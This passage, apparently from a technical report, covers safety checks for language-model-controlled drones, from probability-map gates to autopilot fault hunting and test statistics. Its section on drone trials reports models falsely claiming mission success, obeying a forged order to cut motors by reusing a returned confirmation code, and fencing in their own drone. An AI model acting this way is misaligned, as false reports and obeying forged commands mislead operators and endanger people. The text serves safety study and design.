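This approach differs from self-critique, in which a language model reviews its own plan, because it uses an external model. A language model that wrongly assumes the hiker could wade across the stream may well repeat the mistake when it reviews the plan. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues cite studies in which models remained overconfident and failed to recognise gaps in their knowledge. A program that calculates walking times from terrain data doesn't depend on the language model's assumption, but it will also be wrong if the stream is missing from the data.

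The idea follows earlier work at the University of Notre Dame on "cognitive guardrails" for swarms of search-and-rescue drones. Cleland-Huang and colleagues designed those guardrails to govern the high-level recommendations of their language model, the same one that changed its answer about the blue and black bicycle.

The same five parts could work for other tasks. For example, if a language model proposes positions for a group of drones, a geometry program could measure how far those positions deviate from the intended formation and check whether any two drones would be too close. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues outlined this case but tested only the search-and-rescue system.

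### From a photograph to a search plan

In that system, a drone photographs a possible clue and sends the picture and its location to a four-stage pipeline. Each stage uses a language or vision-language model. In the paper's main example, the missing person is an elderly man who wears glasses.

| Stage | Task | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner | Describe the object in the picture | Broken glasses with a cracked lens, on a rock |
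| Relevance checker | Compare the object with the description of the missing person | High relevance |
| Task planner | List areas to search, in order of priority | Two sections of trail, then part of a lake |
| Triager | Decide who should act | Any suitable drone in the group |

Each of the last three stages also retrieves up to five pieces of written advice, for example that a clue is more likely to be relevant if it matches the person's known clothing. The task planner chooses from named areas around the clue. The triager can give the search to the drone that found the clue, pass it to the whole group or ask a human to review it.

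The example shows how an error could spread. The caption mentions only a rock, but the relevance checker's explanation places the glasses beside a dirt path. The task planner receives this explanation, and its first two suggestions are trails. The published example may omit an input that mentioned the path. If it doesn't, the model invented the path and the task planner relied on it.

Zheng and colleagues recommend that components exchange such facts through explicit interfaces that give each fact's source, its uncertainty and how long it remains valid. A path with no source would then be easy to spot. The Notre Dame team checks only the final plan, arguing that the stages already contain some self-checks and that a separate envelope for each one would add complexity and running time. With only this final check, an invented path can go unnoticed if it is a plausible place to search.

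### A map of where the person could be

The external model divides the search region into small cells and estimates how likely the missing person is to be in each one:

probability of a cell ∝ reachability × affinity

Reachability measures how easily the lost person could have walked to a place from the last known position, given the distance, slopes and water. Affinity measures how strongly features such as trails, roads and shorelines attract lost people. The program covers 11 types of feature, and the influence of each decreases smoothly with distance.

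For the hiker, a cell on the trail might have a reachability of 0.8 and an affinity of 0.5, which multiply to a score of 0.4. A cell in the wood might have the same affinity but a reachability of 0.1 because of the stream. Its score is 0.05, so the hiker is eight times as likely to be in the trail cell.

The program then groups neighbouring cells into areas that a drone can search. A large area may have a high total probability because of its size, so the program divides each area's total by the number of unsearched cells in it. It then scales the results to add up to 1 to get the scores, q, that the gate uses.

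An area's probability on the map falls if the drones search it and find nothing. If they find a relevant clue, probability rises around the clue or along the route it suggests. A second, much simpler check, the Mission Cost Evaluator, compares the time and power a plan would need with set limits.

### One gate decision

The gate first calculates the proposed area's rank and ratio. The rank is the area's position in the list of areas, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. The ratio is the area's score divided by the best area's score. Both are necessary because the second-best of 100 areas has a high rank even if it is far less likely than the best.

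The gate also measures how uncertain the map is, using normalised entropy:

H = −Σ q log q / log n

where n is the number of areas. H is 0 if one area has all the probability and 1 if all areas are equally likely. As H rises, each threshold moves in a straight line from a strict value to a loose one:

threshold = strict + H × (loose − strict)

The gate approves a plan if both its rank and its ratio reach the approval thresholds. Otherwise, it asks a person if either number reaches a lower review threshold, and rejects the plan if neither does. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose there are five areas:

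| Area | Total probability | Cells | Score q | Rank | Ratio | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail | 20% | 50 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Approve |
| Near bank of the stream | 15% | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.63 | Approve |
| Edge of the near wood | 20% | 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Ask a person |
| Meadow | 25% | 250 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Ask a person |
| Wood on the far bank | 20% | 400 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.13 | Reject |

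These scores give H = 0.88, which puts the thresholds close to their loose values:

| Threshold | Strict | Loose | At H = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank for approval | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Ratio for approval | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Rank for review | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Ratio for review | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The language model proposed the wood on the far bank. Its rank of 0 and ratio of 0.13 fall below all four thresholds, so the gate rejects the plan.

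Suppose a witness then reports seeing the hiker on the trail, and the five scores become 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. H falls to 0.46, and the approval thresholds rise to 0.76 for rank and 0.62 for ratio. The near bank's ratio is now only 0.13, so the gate refers the decision to a person instead of approving a search there.

The gate therefore approves plans more freely when the map is less certain, whereas the margin before a physical limit has to grow with uncertainty. Looser approval makes sense for a search, because if all areas are about equally likely, a drone loses little by searching the second-best one. But entropy measures only how widely the probability is spread. If the witness saw somebody else, the map is concentrated in the wrong place, and the gate will apply strict thresholds to correct plans.

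The check is also much slower than a physical monitor. The pipeline took about 12 seconds per clue, and the map program took from 3 seconds for a region of about 1 square kilometre to 1 minute for one of about 66 square kilometres. A geofence that slow would be useless, but a drone can continue its current search while it waits for a decision about the next one.

### Ten missions and no flights

The researchers tested the system on ten written search missions, two in each of five regions of the United States. They based five on reports of real searches and invented the rest. Team members who had not developed the pipeline or the map wrote the missions.

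Each mission had seven variants. One contained a relevant clue, such as a missing child's red mittens. The others used a distorted picture, an irrelevant object, different drone conditions, different weather, or one of two more remote locations. Combining the variants with five values for the time since the last sighting gave 350 tests.

The pipeline judged 57 of 60 clues correctly. It rejected all ten irrelevant objects and missed three of the 50 relevant ones. A bird blocked the view of one clue, and in another mission the model didn't recognise the significance of campfire smoke. The researchers conclude that clue interpretation needs little external checking. This may be too optimistic, because ten correct rejections are compatible with a true error rate on irrelevant objects of up to about 26% at 95% confidence. The irrelevant objects were also easy to dismiss. For example, an old boot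 in a search for a three-year-old girl is much easier to rule out than a bicycle of the wrong colour.

The researchers then passed the search plans to the gate, first without using the clue to update the map:

| Gate's decision | Clue near the active search area | Remote clue |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 53% | 26% |
| Ask a person | 43% | 30% |
| Reject | 5% | 44% |

When they updated the map before checking the plans, approvals rose in both groups.

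The paper reports these results for 360 tests, 240 near the search area and 120 remote, but describes only 350. The irrelevant objects should not have led to any search plans, so the design should have produced at most 300 plans. The reported totals would fit six elapsed times instead of five, so the team may have added one. The difference probably doesn't affect the overall pattern.

The more important problem is that an approval rate doesn't measure whether the gate's decisions were correct. The map assigns less probability to places far away or hard to reach, so the gate was almost bound to approve fewer plans for remote clues. The result shows that the program works as designed, but not that the approved plans were good or the rejected ones bad. A genuine clue in a remote place may mean that the person walked further than the map predicted, and rejecting the plan would then be a serious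 mistake.

To measure correctness, experienced search coordinators could judge the same plans without seeing the gate's decisions. Researchers could also check whether, in past searches, the gate would have sent drones closer to where rescuers found the person.

The tests involved no flights and validated only the map, not the Mission Cost Evaluator. They also didn't compare an external check with self-critique of the whole plan, so the claim that the external check works better is still a hypothesis, as Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues acknowledge. The paper lists the language model as GPT-4.0, most likely GPT-4o from 2024. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, leaving the envelope less to correct, but the tests don't measure how much less.

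### Evidence from the component under test

The map update also weakens the envelope's independence. The program updates the map whenever the pipeline rates a clue's relevance as medium or higher, then uses the new map to check the pipeline's plan. One mistake can therefore affect both the plan and the check.

Suppose the pipeline mistakes an old hat in the wood on the far bank for the hiker's. The update makes each cell in the wood ten times as likely, raising its value from 0.05 to 0.50. The wood now has the highest score, so its rank and ratio are both 1. Although nobody has checked the hat, the gate approves a plan it would have rejected before the update.

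A real clue should change the search, so ignoring clues would not solve the problem. A better precaution is to run the gate with both the old and the new map, and to have a person review the plan if it passes only with the new one. That person could look at the photograph of the hat. This would mean more reviews, but they would concentrate on the plans that depend most on the language model's judgement.

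Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues warn that the envelope and the language model may use the same evidence, which can introduce confirmation bias. They suggest adding a monitor that assesses the quality of the evidence and, when confidence is low, calls a person or makes the system more cautious. They also recommend stating exactly what the envelope checks, testing it on unusual cases, auditing its approvals and rejections, and logging the inputs and outcome of every decision. These measures are sensible, but the paper presents them as responses to open challenges and doesn't test them.

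### Rules that constrain a plan

Other researchers write formal rules that every plan must satisfy. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that represents a language model's plan as a series of steps with conditions. A program tries to prove that the plan obeys the rules before the model can use any tool, and a monitor blocks violations while the plan runs. All the plans the system executed complied with the rules, and its task completion rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that prevents the model from generating any action that breaks a rule about the order of events, and also reports full compliance. Both systems control software agents, not drones.

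A search drone could have a rule that it must stay at or above 20 metres until a person confirms that the ground below is clear. If the language model plans to fly to the wood, descend to 10 metres and then ask for confirmation, the program rejects the plan. If the model moves the request before the descent, the plan passes, even though the wood is on the wrong side of the stream. Full compliance means only that the system followed its written rules, and a rule for "search the right place" is hard to write without something like the probability map.

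*EvoPlan* (2026) makes this division explicit. It applies limits in signal temporal logic to a wheeled robot, but only after something else has judged the task appropriate. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) covers both steps for hazards. Its gate first decides whether to authorise a task, then checks the robot's actions against a formal contract. The researchers evaluated it on 230 written tasks, in 30 simulated scenes and on a physical robot. Such a gate can refuse a dangerous request, but it may not stop a search of the wrong wood, because that isn't dangerous in itself.

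*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) uses a language model to write a drone's complete mission plan in one go. A separate layer checks every movement against a range of permitted heights and a geofence. It cancels movements that would cross the fence but changes a forbidden height to the nearest permitted one. That correction could be dangerous if the model had chosen the height to clear a pylon, so the drone would also need an obstacle limit. The paper reports preliminary simulated tests on 108 instructions but gives no success rates.

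Rules can also repair plans. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes systems that change an unsafe plan as little as possible while preserving its goal, much as a command filter does with a steering command. It also describes SAFER, a system in which a second language model adds safety checks and a third scores the plan. These models can assess things that no written rule covers. But if they and the planner were trained on similar data, they may make the same mistakes.

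A formal proof also depends on an accurate description of the drone's tools. *Soteria* assumes that each tool does what its description states. For example, a "fly to" command might report success as soon as the autopilot accepts it, while its description states that success means the drone has arrived. The program can then prove a plan correct, and the drone can still turn for home too early.

### Drone results with newer models

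This mistake occurs in practice. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) tested language models that sent commands to drones through a server with its own safety checks. The main comparison covered eleven model configurations, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. In 20 trials, a model treated an accepted movement command as a completed one, moved on without checking the drone's position, and reported success.

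| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Fly to a point 50 km away, far outside the geofence | The drone stayed inside in all 110 trials. The model refused in 48, and the server blocked the command in 62 |
| Find the nearest hospital, fly there and return | 37 of 51 trials succeeded |
| Supervise a long survey flight | 3 of 9 trials succeeded |
| Obey a forged order to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 m and erase the logs | One of the eleven configurations cut the motors, in all 10 of its trials |

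The models did well on short tasks. Eight of the eleven configurations completed at least 90% of the six ordinary missions on one autopilot program, and seven did on the other. The configuration that cut the motors was Grok 4.20 with reasoning off. The same model refused every time with reasoning on, but one pair of configurations is too little evidence for a general conclusion about reasoning.

The geofence result is strong but unsurprising, because a program needs only simple arithmetic to detect that a point 50 kilometres away is outside the fence. The results for judgement are weaker. Of all 1,037 scored trials, 123 failed, and the model reported success in 62 of those failures. In 30 of those 62, the model only repeated a false success message from the server.

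In one trial, the model output a mission-complete message with a position 1,209 metres from the launch point. A small cognition envelope could have caught this error. The decision being checked would be the claim that the drone has returned, the evidence would be its measured position, and the external model would calculate the distance to the launch point. The gate would reject the claim if the distance exceeded 20 metres, the arrival threshold in these tests. Checking a claim about the drone's position is much easier than checking whether a hiker crossed a stream, so it is a good place to start.

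Another model flew the drone to a hospital, then created and activated a geofence around the hospital. The server then rejected every command that would have brought the drone home. A language model should therefore not be able to change the limits that constrain it, even to make them stricter.

Almost all these trials were simulations, and the researchers wrote both the server and its safety tests. In 27 trials, real drones flew in a netted cage with a safety pilot ready to take over, and 25 of these trials succeeded. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that a guardrail can stop only what it can characterise and can't supply the commander's judgement.

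### Handing doubtful decisions to a person

A cognition envelope needs people to review the cases its external model can't settle, and there may be many such cases. Suppose ten drones each find a possible clue every ten minutes near the active search area. At the 43% review rate from the tests without a map update, a person would have to check about 26 plans an hour. At two minutes each, that would take about 52 minutes. Updating the map increases approvals and could reduce this workload, but the update relies on the pipeline's judgement of the clues.

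Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues recommend measurable criteria for when to call in a person, and a short explanation with each request. The explanation should include the evidence as well as the model's conclusion, because an operator can check little from "High relevance, search Trail-10" alone. With the photograph, the description of the missing person and the trail's rank on the map, the operator can quickly make an independent judgement.

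The request also has to reach a person by a route the language model can't use. Ramos Silva and Burke's server required a confirmation code for dangerous commands such as cutting the motors. It rejected every forged code but sent the real one back to the model that had issued the command. Some models followed the forged order, repeated the command with the real code and cut the simulated drone's motors. The researchers suggest a second confirmation step outside the model's channel but have not built one yet. A button on the operator's own screen would be enough if the model can't press it.

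Engineers also have to decide what the drone does if nobody answers its request. Braking at a geofence is usually safe, but rejecting or delaying a search plan can lead to a death if the missing person is in the area it covers. In the Notre Dame system, the drone continues its current task while the request is pending. That is reasonable when the current area is about as promising as the new one. If a clue makes the new area more urgent, such as a child's red mitten beside a cold stream, the request should go to the top of the operator's list, and to a second person if the operator doesn't respond within a minute or two.

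## Testing whether the envelope holds

So far, the evidence for the inspection drone's envelope is mostly calculations. Testing has to show whether the limits are right, whether the enforcement keeps the drone within them, and whether the drone can still do its job. A drone can pass on one of these and fail on another. If it never takes off, it stays within every limit but can't inspect anything. It can also stay within every limit in flight and still fall on someone walking under the power line, because no limit covers people on foot.

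### What to measure

| Question | Measures | For the inspection drone |
|---|---|---|
| Are the limits right? | Harm that occurs while every limit holds | Share of test flights in which somebody gets hurt or something gets damaged without a breach |
| Does the enforcement keep them? | Breaches, missed interventions, smallest distance left | How often the drone goes more than 30 m from the line, and how close it comes otherwise |
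| Is the system still useful? | Needless interventions, completed tasks, time taken | Stops per hour that nobody needed, and share of inspections completed |

Answering the first question requires a definition of harm that doesn't refer to the limits, because testers who score flights only by the limits can't discover that one is missing. Testers can apply such a definition in a simulator, which records the true positions of the drone, the wires, the cars and the people.

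The rate of missed interventions is the share of necessary interventions that the monitor made too late or not at all. The rate of needless interventions is the share of harmless situations in which the monitor acted. To learn whether an intervention was necessary, testers can replay the simulated flight with the monitor off and see whether the drone breaks the limit. Without a reference like this, a test only counts how often a check acts. The search-mission tests of the cognition envelope had this weakness.

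Moving the monitor's threshold trades missed interventions against needless ones. Suppose the monitor keeps predicting where the inspection drone would stop if it braked now, and intervenes when that point reaches a set distance from the power line. The limit is 30 metres, and the prediction error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 metres. On harmless approaches, the planner turns back by itself, and the furthest predicted stopping point averages 22 metres from the line, with a standard deviation of 3 metres.

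| Predicted stopping point that triggers braking | Missed interventions | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 50% | 0.4% |
| 28 m | 16% | 2.3% |
| 26 m | 2.3% | 9% |
| 24 m | 0.13% | 25% |
| 22 m | 0.003% | 50% |

The effect of these percentages in service depends on how often each situation arises. Suppose the drone approaches the edge 20 times an hour and one approach in 1,000 is dangerous. With the threshold at 26 metres, the drone makes about two needless stops an hour and crosses the limit once in 2,200 hours. At 24 metres, it makes five needless stops an hour and crosses the limit once in 37,000 hours. Only the 24-metre threshold would meet the Swiss target of less than one escape in 10,000 hours, but almost every stop would be needless.

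A better prediction improves both rates. If the error's standard deviation fell to 1 metre, the threshold could move out to 27 metres. Missed interventions would stay at 0.13%, and needless ones would fall from 25% to 5%.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines similar measures for monitors of learned components. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the performance lost because of the monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a network for vision-based landing that made errors on about 20% of images. Three kinds of monitor together correctly rejected about half of the error sources, at an availability cost of about 0.3. An aircraft using them would lose substantial performance and still receive many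 of the wrong outputs.

### Proof over a simplified mission

Formal verification checks every case in a model rather than a sample of cases. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues) applies it to single-drone missions using an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions.

The engineer describes the stages of the mission, how the drone moves and uses charge at each step, and what it must not do. The engineer also sets bounds on the surroundings, such as the number of obstacles and no-fly zones and the range of permitted heights. The solver searches for any arrangement within those bounds that leads to a violation. If one exists, the solver returns it with the flight path, which the engineer can replay. If none exists, the mission meets its requirements in every arrangement the model allows.

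Random testing would be unlikely to match this. If one arrangement in a million is dangerous, 1,000 random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding it.

However, the result holds only for the model. Ul Ain and colleagues represent the mission as discrete steps, with no camera images or neural network. If the steps are too long, the model can miss a drone that cuts across the corner of a no-fly zone between steps. The method is therefore most useful early in a project, for example to check whether the return rule ever sends the drone through a no-fly zone.

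### Searching for failures

Engineers usually have to treat a complete drone's software as a black box that they can run but not analyse. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures happen.

To find a failure, the engineer supplies a simulator, a limit written as a formula, and ranges for disturbances such as wind and sensor errors. A search program varies the disturbances and returns a flight that breaks the limit. The program can decide what to try next using the robustness value, which measures how far a flight is from breaking the limit.

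Suppose the inspection drone stays at least 12 metres inside its area limit in still air. A wind of 8 metres per second towards the road reduces that smallest distance to 3.5 metres, and adding a position error of 3 metres reduces it to 0.5 metres. When the program then delays braking by another 0.2 seconds, the drone ends up 1.1 metres outside the limit. The first three flights all stayed inside, so pass-or-fail results alone would have given the program no basis for continuing in that direction.

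Robustness can also mislead a search. Corso and colleagues note that quantities with large values can dominate the robustness value. If one formula combines distances of a few metres with a battery reserve of hundreds of seconds, for example, the search may concentrate on the battery and neglect the distance. Engineers can rescale the quantities, but they need to know their ranges first. They can also make the search favour common disturbances, so that it finds likely failures. Even then, a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the system has none.

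Researchers compare such search programs in the UAV Testing Competition, which began in 2024 and ran again in 2025 and 2026. According to *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), entrants place box-shaped obstacles in a 70-by-40-metre area. A simulated drone must fly its mission among them using PX4-Avoidance, an open-source obstacle-avoidance program. Entrants score points for tests that bring the drone close to an obstacle and for making their tests different from one another.

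*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes an entry to a 2025 competition in which a flight counted as dangerous if the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. One test can take several minutes in the detailed simulator, so the entry first used a simpler simulator, about ten times faster, to predict which obstacle layouts were worth running. This makes good use of limited time, but it can discard a layout that is dangerous only because of something the simpler simulator leaves out.

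The scores compare test generators. They don't measure how often PX4-Avoidance fails in normal use, because entrants deliberately choose difficult layouts. The danger threshold also needs to match the envelope. A flight that passed 3 metres from a pylon would break the inspection drone's 5-metre obstacle limit, but the competition would not count it as dangerous.

Some failures need a more complicated rule than a minimum distance. *SAFLITE* (2024), which uses language models to choose promising tests, includes a policy for releasing a parachute. The drone may release it only if the motors are armed, the drone is not climbing or in either of two acrobatic flight modes, and its height is above a set minimum. Tests can show whether the software follows this policy, but people still have to judge whether the policy is right. For instance, if the inspection drone disarmed its motors to end a flight,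 the policy would keep the parachute closed when the drone needed it.

### Faults in PX4 and ArduPilot

PX4 and ArduPilot are two of the most widely used open-source autopilots. Both have geofences and failsafes, which are automatic responses to events such as a low battery or a lost radio link. An operator might build a safety envelope on these functions, so a fault in them could cause the envelope to fail.

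In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for such faults. One model reads selected parts of the code and proposes a fault, another writes and runs a simulated flight to provoke it, and a third checks the flight log. In a preliminary trial, GPT-5.4 found a known fault in all three attempts when given only the relevant code, but in none when given the full source files.

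The system proposed 428 faults. It set aside 235 that needed particular hardware to test, and dismissed another 46 after checking the flight logs. Two experts reviewed the remaining 147 and rejected 40. After removing duplicates, they had 105 previously unknown faults:

| Type of fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandled input | 57 | The autopilot accepts a circular fence with a negative radius |
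| Inconsistent internal data | 29 | PX4 switches to its hold mode after a pause command, but the drone flies on to the next waypoint |
| Departure from the message standard | 11 | PX4 reads a setting for how to leave a holding circle as a compass heading |
| Missing safeguard | 8 | The autopilot carries out a command without checking it against the fence |

No position is within −50 metres of a point, so a drone can never comply with a fence that requires it to stay within that distance. A keep-out fence with a negative radius may protect less than intended. A safety monitor that checked only the reported flight mode would miss the pause fault. To confirm that a drone is hovering, the monitor has to check its speed.

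Another fault can occur when the fence changes during a mission. PX4 checks the mission against the fence before the mission starts. If the operator later uploads a no-fly zone that covers part of the route, PX4 accepts the zone but doesn't reliably recheck the mission, so the drone can fly into the zone. An operator who closed off part of the power line because a helicopter was landing there might wrongly assume that the drone would stay away.

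The true number of faults is probably higher. In a separate test, the model that reads flight logs missed 6 of 25 genuine faults, so some of the 46 dismissed cases may have been real. However, Liang and colleagues confirmed the faults only in simulation, and some are more dangerous than others.

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) examines how an autopilot, a mission program and a human pilot interact. The researchers tested Drone Response, search-and-rescue software that controls drones through the PX4 autopilot. They used fuzzing, which means running software many times with varied inputs. In each simulated flight, their tool waits for a chosen state, such as take-off, and after a random delay triggers an event, such as the pilot taking over.

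In 248 hours the tool ran 11,160 tests, of which 77 failed. The researchers traced the failures to 11 causes. Three were errors in the tool's own rules for passing a test, and eight were genuine faults. Three of these involved the fence:

- After a breach triggered a return, the software ignored the pilot's attempt to take control until the drone had landed.
- When the fence was set only to warn, the software ignored the same attempt after a breach.
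- When automatic control resumed during a landing after a breach, the drone used an outdated target position and flew jerkily.

Another fault depended on when the pilot tried to take control during take-off. The software ignored the command in all 20 runs when it came in the first second, in 65% of runs when it came between one and five seconds, and in none when it came later.

Seven of the eight faults involved changes of mode or state. The development team had found only one of these in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. Ordinary missions seldom include a pilot taking over at a particular second, so flying more of them would not have helped much.

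### How many clean runs are enough

The tool concentrated on difficult moments, so the 77 failures in 11,160 tests don't mean that Drone Response fails on 0.7% of flights. To estimate a failure rate in service, engineers need independent trials in conditions that represent normal use.

Suppose the probability of a failure in one trial is p. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean series would occur only 5% of the time:

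(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The last column assumes 20 approaches to the edge per hour.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 171 years |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so 300 trials with one failure give a bound of about 1.6%. If engineers fix the fault, they have to start a new series of trials, because the old ones tested different software.

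Running the same simulation 300 times with identical settings counts as only one trial, and 300 flights on a calm afternoon provide little evidence about performance in gusts. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, recommend that a separate team keep the final test data for a learned component away from its developers. Otherwise the developers may tune the component until it passes, and the test results will overstate its performance in service.

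Engineers would need 3 billion flight hours without a failure to support aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours in this way. Even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to fly that many hours.

Engineers therefore divide the target among several parts. In an example by Durand and colleagues, an erroneous pitch angle is allowed only once in a billion landing approaches, but the learned component is allowed to fail to detect the runway once in 10,000, because conventional systems check its output and limit its effect. About 30,000 approaches without a detection failure would support the 1-in-10,000 figure, and that many are feasible in a simulator. But the division works only if the other systems don't fail for the same reason as the learned component.

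### Estimating rare failures

A simulator can also run rare conditions more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Each failure counts in proportion to how common its conditions are in service:

estimated failure rate = average of (1 if the run fails, otherwise 0) × p(x) / q(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of conditions x in service, and q(x) is their probability in the tests.

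Suppose strong gusts occur on one flight in 10,000. An engineer simulates 500 flights with strong gusts and 500 without, and 40 of the flights with gusts fail. The estimated rate is 0.0001 × 40/500, or 8 failures in a million flights. Ordinary random testing would take an average of about 125,000 flights to encounter one such failure.

The 500 clean flights without strong gusts support only a failure rate below 0.6%, a limit 750 times higher than this estimate. The estimate is therefore credible only if there is other evidence that failures are extremely rare in ordinary wind.

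Bayesian safety validation chooses the test conditions automatically. It starts with a few simulations and fits a surrogate, a simple statistical model that predicts failure under untested conditions. It uses the surrogate to pick the most informative conditions for the next simulations, then updates it with the results. Finally, it combines the surrogate's predictions with how often each condition occurs to estimate the overall failure rate. Durand and colleagues base their proposal for certifying vision-based landing on such a method.

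A surrogate model gives the engineer a map of dangerous conditions and a failure rate without running the detailed simulator millions of times. But it may miss a small region of failures between the tested points, such as a fault that occurs only when the sun is behind a pylon. The failure rate will also be wrong if the engineer misjudges how often each condition occurs.

### Proof for some conditions, simulation for the rest

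Engineers can spend less time on simulation if they can prove that the system is safe in part of its operating conditions. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a simulated quadrotor flying along a wall in wind. The drone must keep a minimum distance from the wall and the ground, but must approach either one whenever it is far enough away. The second requirement prevents it from passing the test by staying in one place.

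The engineer first writes a contract for each component, stating what the component guarantees and under which conditions. For example, the satellite receiver's position error stays within a bound if reception is good. A second position estimate, from camera and inertial data, has the same kind of guarantee in light wind. A filter takes the median of these two estimates and its own previous result, so one bad estimate has a limited effect.

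The team proved the contracts of the filter and the controllers in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. An AI coding tool wrote the proofs in a few minutes. The contracts for the sensors and for the drone's response to commands were assumptions that stand in for manufacturers' specifications and measurements.

In 53% of the scenes, all the conditions held, so the proof covered them and nobody had to simulate them. The researchers spent the full eight hours of computing time on the other 47%. They could then state with 99.9% confidence that the drone meets its requirements in at least 99.81% of scenes. Eight hours of simulation without the proof supported a figure of 99.61%. The combined method reached 99.64% in four hours.

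At 99.9% confidence, n scenes without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 6.9/n, instead of 3/n. The two eight-hour results are therefore consistent with about 3,600 and 1,800 scenes without a failure. About 1,900 of the 3,600 would have been counted as successes on the basis of the proof and its assumptions, without being simulated.

The assumptions therefore need strong evidence. If the drone failed in 1% of the scenes that the proof covers, this alone would add 0.53 percentage points to its failure rate, nearly three times the 0.19% that the combined result allows. Vin and colleagues also leave open how far simulator results apply to a real drone.

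### From simulator to flight

A series of simulated flights without a failure puts an upper limit on the failure rate only in that simulator. Suppose the simulator uses a delay of 0.6 seconds before braking and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, but the real drone takes 0.7 seconds and decelerates at 3.6. From 8 metres per second, the real drone travels 14.5 metres before it stops, instead of 12.8. Simulating 3,000 more flights would not reveal this error because they would all use the same wrong values.

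Hardware-in-the-loop tests remove part of this gap. Engineers connect the drone's own flight computer to a simulator, which sends it artificial sensor signals and receives its motor commands. They can then measure delays on the real processor under full load, crash the planner's software, freeze the position data or hold back messages. Using the real processor matters for faults like the ignored take-off command, because software may run at a different speed on a small onboard computer than on a desktop. But the simulator still calculates the wind and the drone's motion, so any error in its braking model remains.

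Real flights test that model. Chambers and colleagues flew a six-rotor drone outdoors with the same software version and tried to reproduce six of their eight faults. They left out one fault because they couldn't control the satellite signals, and another because the test might have caused a crash. Two of the fence faults did not appear in flight. The simulator may have created them, or the flights may have missed the timing needed to trigger them. A few flights aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

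In a boundary flight, testers deliberately try to make the aircraft leave its envelope, as the human pilot did on the modified F-16. On the inspection drone, a test program can replace the planner and command full speed towards the boundary. Other flights can repeat this with a heavier load, a nearly empty battery or a false offset in the position. The testers need a virtual boundary over empty ground and a safety pilot. They also need an independent position measurement, because the drone's own log would contain the same position error as the monitor.

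Testers should record the drone's remaining distance to the boundary as well as whether it crossed. If 60 flights end an average of 6 metres inside the boundary, with a standard deviation of 1.2 metres, the boundary is five standard deviations from the average. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a crossing would be about 3 in 10 million. But 60 flights can't establish that the extreme cases follow a normal distribution, and 60 flights without a crossing support only the claim that the crossing rate is below 5%. The measured distances are more useful for checking and correcting the simulator than for estimating the chance of a crossing.

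### Checking the monitor's own code

A correct limit provides no protection if the monitor's program calculates it wrongly. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental vehicles. An engineer writes the conditions to watch for, and Copilot translates them into C, a language that runs on flight computers. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, which tries to prove that each monitor's translation is correct.

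The proof compares the original conditions with the C program one time step at a time. It first shows that both start in matching states. It then shows that if their states match at one step and they receive the same inputs, they raise the same alarms and their states match at the next step. Given the same inputs, the two therefore raise the same alarms however long the drone flies.

This check found several errors in Copilot itself. One affected a function that returns the sign of a number. For an input of 0, the C program returned 1 instead of 0. If a monitor used this function to tell which side of the power line the drone was on, the error would appear only when the drone was exactly over the line, so a random test could easily miss it.

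Scott and colleagues used the tool on monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. These monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a satellite signal. The team also ran random tests to check that the monitors didn't crash or exceed their time and memory limits.

The proof relies on the compiler to translate the C program into machine code correctly. For decimal numbers, it shows that both versions perform the same operations in the same order, but not that rounding errors are small enough. It covers behavior only up to the alarm, so it doesn't show that the drone then brakes. If the engineer's conditions allow a fence with a negative radius, the C program will allow it too, and the proof will still succeed.

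### A test plan for the area limit

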